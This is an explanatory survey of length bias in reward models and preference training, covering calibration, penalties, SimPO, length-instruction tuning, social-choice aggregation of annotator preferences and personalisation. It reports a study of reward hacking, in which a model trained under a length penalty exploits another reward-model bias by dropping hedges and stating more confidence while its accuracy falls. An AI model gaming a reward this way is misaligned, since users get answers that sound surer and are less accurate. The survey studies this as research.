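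Calibration improved nearly all of the 33 reward models tested on RewardBench. With a small length penalty added, the average gain was 3.1 percentage points and the worst loss was about 1 point. Selecting DPO pairs with the calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tested the method in 2026 with five reward models and best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models scored shorter answers higher after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher after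 calibration. The effect on quality was mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy in mathematics dropped by 3.6 points in one case.

For example, a reward model might tend to score essays higher than one-line answers but show no length bias between two essays on the same topic. The average score still rises with length, so calibration takes more off the longer essay, even though there was no bias to correct.

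### Learning the shape of the bias

A constant penalty per token assumes that reward rises with length in a straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let a small network learn the curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model. The small network then sees only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward. Finally, they continue training the reward model with the loss

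Bradley–Terry loss + |corr(r, f(length))|

where f(length) is the small network's prediction. The two networks take turns, eight training steps each, so that the curve keeps up with the reward model as it changes.

In their experiments, reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. A 400-token answer then gains 1 point from the bias, but a penalty of 0.01 points per token would subtract 4.

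Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to label pairs from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and trained a chat model on those labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the model before DPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when they chose the shorter one | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
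|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

With Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting raised the win rate by only 2 points over the ordinary reward model but cut the average length from 267 tokens to 189. The researchers attribute the improvement to the curve. They left post-hoc calibration out of the comparison, although it would have been the most informative alternative because its short line segments can also follow a curve.

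### Penalties during optimisation

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a length penalty while training the chat model:

adjusted reward = r − α × length

This takes one line of code, but α is hard to set. Huang and colleagues used 0.001 per character, which lowers an answer's score by one point for every 1,000 characters. That is a large penalty for a reward model whose scores mostly lie between −2 and 2, but a tiny one for a model whose scores range from −50 to 50. When they used reward models to rank chat models, this penalty improved most of the rankings, had no effect with one reward model and made another's ranking worse. The best α can also change during training as the model's answers change.

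*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead uses group relative reward rescaling (GR³). The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B using Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts with an automated judge. Standard GRPO doubled the average answer from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With GR³, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers grew at first, then shrank once quality had stabilised. Automated judges tend to reward length, so a gain of this size at nearly the same length is good evidence that a model can improve without writing more. It doesn't show that 1,178 tokens is the right length.

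DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so Park and colleagues put the penalty into the objective from which DPO is derived. They replace r with r − α × length and solve for the reward as before:

r(answer) = β log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) + β log Z + α × length

Z cancels again, and the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − β log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) + α(length of chosen − length of rejected) )

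The plus sign above follows from the derivation, though it may look wrong for a penalty. The length term accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the model has less to learn from a pair in which the longer answer won. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer adds 0.5 inside the brackets. At the start of training, that pair has a weight of 0.38 instead of the usual 0.5, while a pair whose winner is 50 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.62. A developer who gets the sign wrong will train for longer answers, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports having to reverse the sign in the published formula.

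A stronger KL penalty also keeps answers short. Park and colleagues compared it with the length term at equal average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the length term improved the win rate by close to 20% on dialogues and close to 15% on summaries.

### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's sum over tokens with the average log probability per token and drop the comparison with the starting model:

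r(answer) = (β / length) × log p(answer)

If each token has a log probability of −0.9 on average, the sum is −45 for a 50-token answer and −360 for a 400-token one, but the average is −0.9 for both. Without the division, training has to raise the probability of a long chosen answer enormously before it outscores a short rejected one. The loss also requires the chosen answer to win by a margin γ:

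loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ )

The researchers trained Mistral 7B with and without the division by length:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Rank correlation of average log probability with length |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 0.34 |
| DPO | 15.1% | 0.59 |
| SimPO without dividing by length | 11.9% | 0.82 |

Without the division by length, SimPO produced long, repetitive text. With it, Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers were still about as long as they were after DPO. They averaged 1,899 characters before training, with a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, compared with 1,837 characters and 40.3% after DPO, and 1,825 characters and 44.7% after SimPO. Gemma 2 9B's answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters with SimPO, while its win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. Meng and colleagues report that this model also moved from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where people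 vote.

SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard implementation of DPO and used about 10% less memory, because it doesn't need the starting model during training. Without that model, SimPO also has no direct way to keep the trained model from drifting too far from where it started. The researchers saw no collapse with careful settings but warn that one is possible.

### What the corrections assume

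None of these methods takes a target length as an input. Each still relies on an assumption about how length relates to quality.

| Method | Assumption about length | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | The longer answer should win half the time | Discarded or reweighted comparisons |
| ODIN | Quality has no correlation with length | A retrained reward model |
| Post-hoc calibration | Answers of every length are equally good on average | A sample of scored answers |
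| Bias fitting | Quality has no correlation with the fitted length curve | Two networks trained in turn |
| Length penalty or length term in DPO | Every extra token has the same cost | A search for the right α |
| SimPO | The number of tokens should not affect the score | A search for β and γ, and no KL penalty |

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their own assumption may be false, since people often favour detailed answers and some prompts ask for them.

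### Letting the user set the length

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that all such corrections look for one best length, though many prompts don't have one. A good answer to "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could be a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the reader is using a phone, laptop or voice assistant. The researchers therefore train the model to obey a stated limit, a method they call length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT).

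One method makes new training pairs from existing ones by adding a sentence that sets a maximum number of words. Suppose an annotator chose the 61-word egg answer over the complete 19-word one. With a limit of 71 words, both answers fit and the long one still wins. With a limit of 40 words, the long answer is too long, so the short one wins. If the annotator had chosen the short answer, it would win under both limits. This method produced 5,954 new pairs from the 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs without new human judgements.

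The researchers tested Llama 2 70B on 802 AlpacaEval prompts with added limits. An answer that exceeded its limit lost automatically.

| Training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| DPO with a length term | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| LIFT with DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |

The length term made answers shorter but couldn't adjust their length to a particular request. When the researchers cut the length limits to a tenth of their original size, the model trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them, and the one trained with LIFT exceeded fewer than 10%. Most of LIFT's higher win rate comes from staying within the limits. Among answers that did so, about 13% won with ordinary DPO and 15% with LIFT, so LIFT hardly improved the answers in other ways.

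When prompts stated no limit, the LIFT model wrote 220 words on average and the DPO model 211. Training on limits therefore gave users control without making the default answer shorter. The training pairs covered only maximum lengths, in one fixed wording, and did not include requests such as "at least 100 words" or "a quick answer".

Chat products also offer controls that don't require a word count. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting of low, medium or high. Anthropic added preset styles to its Claude app in November 2024, including Concise and Explanatory. A good test of such a setting would check content as well as length. For example, at the low setting, an answer about soft-boiling an egg should drop the sentence about altitude before it drops the six-minute cooking time.

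Companies also write general rules about length. In the system prompt for Claude 3, the text placed before each conversation, Anthropic asked for concise replies to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for thorough but efficient answers, noting that detail can inform users and redundant text wastes their time. Rules like these leave the model to determine how much a particular question needs. In 2024, the LIFT researchers knew of no systematic test of whether such prompts worked.

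### When the correction removes needed detail

A correction that treats length as worthless will probably harm answers that need to be long. With bias fitting, the reward model agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer 73.6% of the time, down from 80.7%, which looks like evidence of this harm. Zhao and colleagues reply that a reward model can do well on these pairs by relying on length, since one that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. Accuracy could therefore fall without the model getting worse at assessing answers, but their reply doesn't establish whether that happened.

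*Reward Bias Substitution* provides a more direct test. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. At the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, it fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its confidence became less predictive of whether it was right. Without the penalty, training caused none of these changes.

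Trivia questions have short answers, so the model probably had enough room to answer them. The researchers think that the penalty discouraged hedging, which makes answers longer, and that the reward model favoured the more confident answers that resulted. They call this reward bias substitution, because training exploits a different bias once the first no longer increases the reward. The experiment used one small model and a strong penalty, so a milder correction might do less harm. Still, a developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged this correction a success.

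The researchers surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough to rule out this kind of damage. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved but did not measure whether its other habits had changed. The researchers recommend using the corrected reward to train models or select answers, starting from at least two different chat models, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

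A developer could also make the correction depend on the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues, a method that Bu and colleagues proposed in 2025 analyses each prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. It may help, but *Reward Bias Substitution* lists it among five methods for which true quality fell in at least one test.

Post-hoc calibration can be adapted in the same way, since Huang and colleagues found that multiplying the subtracted average by a constant, k, adjusts its strength smoothly. A developer could use a different k for each type of prompt:

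corrected score = score − k × average score at that length

In the example above, full correction (k = 1) gives the long answer a score of 0.3 and the short one 0.5. With k = 0.5, they score 1.2 and 1.1, so the long answer wins again. The order changes at k = 2/3. A k near 1 may suit a request for the capital of France, while a k near 0 may suit a request to explain how a mortgage works.

Ordinary comparisons can't supply these values because they don't separate a preference for more facts from a preference for more words. For each type of prompt, a developer would need comparisons between answers that give the same facts at different lengths. Even then, a novice and an experienced cook who type the same question about eggs would get the same correction, though they may want answers of different lengths.

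## What one shared reward learns from people who differ

Suppose 55% of annotators always choose the shorter of two good answers and 45% always choose the longer. A pooled model, fitted to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them, scores the short answer 0.2 higher. It would learn the same difference if all the annotators hardly cared and each picked the short answer 55% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only as a smaller score difference, so it cannot distinguish opposed tastes from indifference.

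The difference matters because training can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in how often the model writes each answer. With β = 0.1, a model that initially wrote each answer half the time would end up writing the short one 88% of the time. Nearly indifferent users would lose very little, but 45% of the divided population would usually get the answer they always reject.

### Borda count

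With more than two answers, pooling can also rank first an answer that most people would vote against. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

Suppose people rank a short, a medium and a long answer to the same question, all correct. From best to worst, 55% rank them short, medium, long, and 45% rank them medium, long, short.

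| Answer | Preferred to short | Preferred to medium | Preferred to long | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Medium | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Long | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although 55% of people prefer the short one to it.

This happens because, where the loss is lowest, each answer's predicted win shares must have the same total as its actual ones. Here the fitted scores put medium 0.53 above short and 1.52 above long. They predict that medium beats short 63% of the time and long 82% of the time, which adds up to 1.45, medium's actual total. The individual predictions are still wrong, since only 45% prefer medium to short, but no set of three scores can match all three votes.

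The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equal chances of drawing any pair of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real datasets often have only two answers per prompt, and a network can't adjust one score without affecting others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how far the reward model's ranking can then depart from Borda count. Given two answers, a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features can give the lower score to the one every annotator prefers.

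The survey also covers the case where some answers come up more often than others. An answer's score then depends on how it does against a randomly drawn candidate. In the example, medium wins only if more than 10% of the candidates are long, and otherwise short wins. A developer could therefore change the preferred length by sampling from a wordier model, even if no annotator's preferences changed. Near-duplicates have a similar effect, because paraphrases of one answer count as separate candidates. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer then has to decide whether a wordier version of an answer is a near-duplicate.

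Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before they fit the reward model. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. Short beats both of its rivals by 55 to 45, so it now wins. This processing step would change the default length even though people's preferences are the same.

### A compromise or a distortion

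The case for the medium answer is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% rank the short one last. Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others reject. If a chat model can have only one default length, Borda count seems a reasonable way to choose it.

One objection to Borda count is that a majority would vote to replace the medium answer with the short one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of the rule, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Halpern and colleagues add the classic criticism that Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones. Where people rank the long answer can also decide which of the other two wins, which is odd because nobody ranks the long answer first.

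Which side is right depends partly on how much people care, which can't be inferred from their choices. Suppose that moving from short to medium answers lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each person in the larger group and raises it by 5 for each person in the smaller group. Average satisfaction then rises by 1.7 points. If each person in the larger group instead loses 5 points and each person in the smaller group gains 1, the average falls by 2.3. People would make the same choices in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

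Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Pooled training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Most users then have a little less to read, but a low-income student may miss information they need to afford college. The salmonella warning in the egg answer is similar. A compromise on length is much harder to defend when a few readers badly need a sentence the others would cut than when people differ mildly over how much explanation they like.

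Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two-thirds of the people who like short answers falsely chose long over medium, medium's total would fall to 1.08 and short would win. Hired annotators probably know too little about one another's votes to try this.

### Contested pairs in real data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often annotators prefer opposite answers, and why. They first released this work in 2024, so the models they tested are now old. They used individual judgements from two datasets:

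- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant.
- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs, including those that the published version left out for high disagreement. The researchers worked out preferences from the difference between each annotator's scores for the two answers.

A pair counted as contested if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

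The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Other causes included refusals and safety. For example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. If the samples are representative, disagreement about verbosity affects about 15% of all MultiPref pairs and 11% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. People can therefore favour longer answers on average and still often disagree about length.

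Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. The share of contested pairs can't establish this, because four annotators with the same taste who each depart from it 20% of the time would be unanimous on only 41% of pairs. The researchers' labels for the causes of disagreement are better evidence, but they are the researchers' judgments rather than reasons the annotators gave. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The researchers also labelled only contested pairs. Many pairs the annotators agreed on probably differ in length too, so a visible difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

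The findings about reward models don't depend on these labels. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most annotators rated the answers equally. When annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for pairs with an agreed winner. Training Bradley–Terry models on every annotator's label instead of the majority label made their predictions less confident, but did not help them tell contested pairs from agreed ones.

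### When several answers are acceptable

An annotator who has to choose a winner may have been happy with both answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this by asking 20 Malaysian participants whether each answer was acceptable. The study used 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and each answer was judged by three participants. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one answer to a prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants.

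The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for the supported answers that a single-winner rule discards. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have left about 80% of prompts with two or more supported answers. The observed 79% therefore shows that participants were often willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones.

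The study did not vary length and is too small to represent Malaysia, but its method would be useful for studying length. If most people who prefer the long answer also find the short one acceptable, a short default does them little harm. A forced choice doesn't show this, because it records the same vote from someone who mildly prefers the long answer and someone who can't use the short one.

### Alternatives to a single pooled score

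Researchers have proposed several ways to keep information about disagreement, and these need different information about the annotators.

| Method | What it learns | What the developer must know about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | One score per answer | Nothing |
| Reward distribution | A range of scores per answer | No identities, but repeated judgements or separate quality labels help |
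| Group rewards | One score per answer for each group | Each person's group, or enough choices per person to infer it |
| Worst-off group | One chat model, trained on all the group rewards | The groups, and how to compare their scores |
| Matched ensemble | Several reward models | The share of people who prefer each answer |

**Reward distributions.** Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

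P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides people should have a large σ. The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A related model predicts a probability for each of several score levels. When the researchers ranked answers by the bottom end of that model's predicted range, the harmful answer ranked higher for 13% of the prompts. For length, the same approach would favour answers that few people strongly dislike.

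In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an improved mean-and-variance model predicted individual choices as well as a Bradley–Terry model and was better at detecting contested pairs. Given one strongly contested pair and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it would rank the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the Bradley–Terry model, which is slightly worse than guessing. The mean-and-variance model would still miss many contested pairs.

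Pairwise choices alone don't determine the spread of rewards. If 55% of people choose A, the mean rewards of the two answers could be 0.126 apart with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 1.26 apart with one of 10. Fang and colleagues solve this by giving each answer two extra labels, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. In their experiments, these labels came from other reward models and model judges, so any length bias in those could carry over.

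A normal distribution also has only one peak, so two opposed groups look like one group with a wide range of tastes. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to turn random noise into possible rewards, which can form several peaks. They report that the predictions had more distinct peaks when human annotators disagreed more. Two peaks still don't show which users belong to which group, and averaging the predicted rewards to train a chat model produces a single score again.

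**Group rewards.** A developer can fit one reward model to the people who like short answers and another to those who like long ones. The developer might identify these groups with a survey or from patterns in people's choices. Using choices requires more than one per person, because single choices can't distinguish opposed tastes from indifference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of tastes under certain assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, which requires rankings of at least three answers.

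*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains one chat model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose 95% of people value the short, medium and long answers at 3, 2 and 0, and 5% value them at 0, 3 and 2. The short answer has the highest average value, at 2.85, compared with 2.05 for the medium one. The worst-off rule chooses the medium answer because both groups value it at 2 or more, while each of the other answers is worth 0 to one group. It would choose the same answer even if the smaller group were 1% of users.

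This requires scores that are comparable between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, and moving it for one group can change which group counts as worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also questions whether the method still protects a minority that supplies very little data. According to *MPO* (2025), training several reward models and balancing their objectives takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

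**Matched ensembles.** *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward models without assigning people to groups. It fits them so that the share of models scoring one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. If people disagree about length, 11 of 20 reward models could score short answers higher and nine could score long ones higher. A developer could then train a chat model on each reward model and pick one of the chat models at random for each request.

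*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. The resulting variety can help with creative requests, where people may want several different ideas, but it works badly for length. If 55% of users want short answers and the system randomly writes short ones 55% of the time, users get the length they want on only 50.5% of requests, compared with 55% if it always wrote short answers.

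## How far one person's taste can be learned

A chatbot that could tell which users like short answers could adjust the length of its answers to each user. Learning this from comparisons requires three things. First, people must differ in their length weight (how much an answer's length changes their ratings or choices when its other measured features stay the same), and these differences must last from one conversation to the next. Second, a developer must be able to estimate a person's length weight from that person's own judgements. Third, the estimate must help predict what the person will choose. The evidence for lasting differences is fairly good, but researchers have had little success estimating one person's weight, and personal data has barely improved predictions.

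### Lasting differences between people

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 re-analysis of PRISM, provides the most detailed evidence. It uses 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to the answers to their own opening prompts. It compares only answers to the same prompt, which removes differences between questions and between generous and strict raters. Its regression predicts a rating from the model that wrote the answer, the answer's position on the screen and twelve features of its text.

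Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale. Answers one standard deviation more relevant to the prompt scored 3.69 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. In later turns, where people rated two answers from the same model, longer answers still scored higher, but by only 1.84 points.

These figures are averages over everyone. The researchers measured how much people vary by fitting a model that splits the variation in length weight into a part that stays with the person and a part that changes between conversations. Before fitting it, they divided each rating by the spread of that person's ratings, so that people who use the whole scale wouldn't seem to care more about everything. On this scale, the average length weight was 0.23, and the part that stays with the person had a standard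 deviation of 0.17. If length weights are normally distributed, about two-thirds of people fall between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% tend to prefer the shorter answer.

Chance is unlikely to explain the lasting differences in people's length weights. The researchers simulated datasets without such differences, and their test statistic never exceeded 7.8, compared with 103 in the real data. The length weight also rises with the length of the prompt, so people who habitually write long prompts could seem to have a lasting taste for long answers. Allowing for this hardly changed the result. A simpler method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that lasting differences exist, so the finding depends on the more elaborate model being roughly right.

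### Why six conversations are too few

The same researchers split each participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's weights from each half separately. If the estimates were precise, someone with a high length weight in one half would also have a high one in the other. But the weights from the two halves were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.021 across the twelve features and 0.018 for length.

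These findings are consistent with each other. In a simulation, people had lasting differences as large as the model had estimated, and the same number of conversations as the real participants. The correlation for length was only 0.044, and it rose to only 0.133 when the differences were twice as large.

Participants had a median of six conversations, so half of a typical person's data is three conversations, or about 11 ratings. Those ratings also depend on the content of the answers, the topic and the person's mood. The correlation between the halves is roughly

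s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the spread of people's true length weights and e is the typical error in an estimate from one half. With s = 0.17 and a correlation of 0.044, e is about 0.8, nearly five times the spread that the estimate is supposed to detect. Across 1,396 people, these errors average out well enough to show that people differ, but for any one person they swamp the difference. Someone who rolled each of 1,396 slightly loaded dice six times would have a similar problem. The results might show that the dice were loaded differently, but not which ones favoured sixes.

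The best a developer can do with such an estimate is to blend it with the average:

blended weight = 0.23 + k × (own estimate − 0.23)

Here k is the share of the variation in estimates between people that comes from real differences, which is about 0.08 for six conversations. Suppose a person's own data suggests a length weight of −0.4, which indicates a strong taste for short answers.

| Conversations | k | Blended length weight |
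|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| About 60 | 0.5 | −0.09 |
| About 250 | 0.8 | −0.27 |

After six conversations, the developer should still expect this person to prefer longer answers. The last two rows are extrapolated from the simulated correlation, on the assumption that the person's taste stays the same and that each new conversation is as informative as those in PRISM. Data with a wider range of answer lengths than PRISM's 50-word limit allowed could be more informative.

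### Gains in prediction

The researchers then tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a person will rate higher. They used data from the 1,309 people with at least four conversations, and predicted the ratings in each conversation from information outside it. A pooled model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly.

| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
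|---|---|---|
| Person's comments on length, format and refusals | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Person's own description of the AI they want | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Importance ratings from the survey | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
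| More flexible pooled model instead, no personal data | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The best gain from personal data was 0.13 points, while replacing the linear pooled model with a more flexible one gained 1.11 points. Only one type of personal information produced a gain whose interval was entirely above zero, and the researchers did not correct the intervals for making 12 comparisons. Personal feature weights made the predicted ratings slightly more accurate but did not improve the ordering of the answers.

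The pooled features, together with the model and position, explain 25.6% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. If ratings and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a predictor that explains that much should order about 67% of pairs correctly, which is close to the actual figure. Using each person's true length weight would explain about 3% more of the variation (0.17²) and raise accuracy by about 1 percentage point. With estimates as noisy as those from six conversations, the expected gain is only about 0.1 points, which is too small for this study to detect reliably.

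Short histories are only part of the problem. Even knowing exactly how much weight a person gives to length would rarely change the prediction of which of two PRISM answers they prefer, because the answers were mostly short and differed in many other ways. It might matter more for a choice between a 100-word answer and a 400-word one.

### Stated priorities and requests

Psychologists and economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on. The survey didn't ask about length, and a person's relative priorities did not predict their length weight. The absolute ratings showed one unexpected association, which was that people who cared more about answers reflecting their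 values rewarded length less.

Participants' comments after each conversation were more useful. About 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers, and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. In the fitted model, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a length weight 6.16 points lower than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Very few people are that consistent, and a typical difference between people (one standard deviation) changed the length weight by only 0.78 points.

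The association was weaker but still held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations (3.50 points instead of 6.16). This makes it less likely that people were just describing the ratings they had just given. However, the rules for detecting requests missed about four-fifths of those an independent reader would have found, and about a quarter of the requests they flagged were wrong, so the true association could be stronger or weaker than the estimate.

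Stated priorities were still related to ratings. People who prioritised an attribute gave higher ratings to answers from models that other participants considered strong on it, although they did not reward simple text measures of that attribute more. Priorities seem to describe qualities that people perceive in an answer, and a wish for "informative" answers leaves open whether 60 words or 250 will seem informative. The reasons people gave for their choices also matched their perceptions of the answer much more closely than its measured features, including length.

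PRISM's short histories might explain the weak link between what people say they prefer and what they choose, but a study with far more data from each person had a similar result. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that Chung and colleagues collected choices from 60 readers for *LiteraryTaste* (2025), with 100 pairs of creative texts per reader. The readers' stated preferences were of limited use for modelling their choices, and noise is a less convincing explanation with that many choices from each reader. Readers may have described qualities that the texts' measured features didn't capture, and taste in fiction may be harder to put into words than taste in the length of an answer.

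### Personal training tested on the same people

Kirk and colleagues tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own past ratings. The 530 PRISM participants who returned in September 2025, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The **base model** was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, without any PRISM data.
- The **pooled model** was the base model after ordinary DPO on all the participants' ratings together.
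- The **personal model** was the base model after personalised DPO, which also learns a code for each participant.
- The **prompted model** was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that read a description of the participant before each conversation. Some descriptions contained only demographics, and others added a GPT-4o summary of the person's past conversations and preferences.

Personalised DPO, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the probability of an answer depend on the user u as well as the prompt. For each comparison, define

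D(u) = β log( p(chosen | u) / q(chosen) ) − β log( p(rejected | u) / q(rejected) )

This is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, except that the model being trained now also sees a code for u. The loss is

loss = −α log σ( D(this person) ) − (1 − α) log σ( D(generic user) )

The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much training relies on the personal term. At 0, every comparison trains only the generic user's code and the shared model, much as in ordinary DPO.

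Suppose two people compare the short and long egg answers and choose differently. In ordinary DPO, their choices push the model in opposite directions and roughly cancel. In personalised DPO, they still cancel in the generic term, but the personal term can make the short answer more likely with one person's code and the long answer more likely with the other's.

Each code consists of ten learned vectors placed before the prompt in the model's input. The method builds each code as a weighted mixture of components shared by all users, so it doesn't have to learn ten vectors from scratch for each person. It uses the generic code for people who have given no ratings.

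In the returning participants' first choice, each model would have won 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Chosen first | Odds of being chosen, relative to base | Average first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | 355 |
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 262 |

Most of the gain came from training on PRISM rather than from personalizing the model. The personal model's odds of being chosen were about 12% higher than the pooled model's, so it would win about 53% of choices between the two. That difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, participants didn't rank the personal model first significantly more often than the pooled one, though they rated it 1.46 points higher out of 100.

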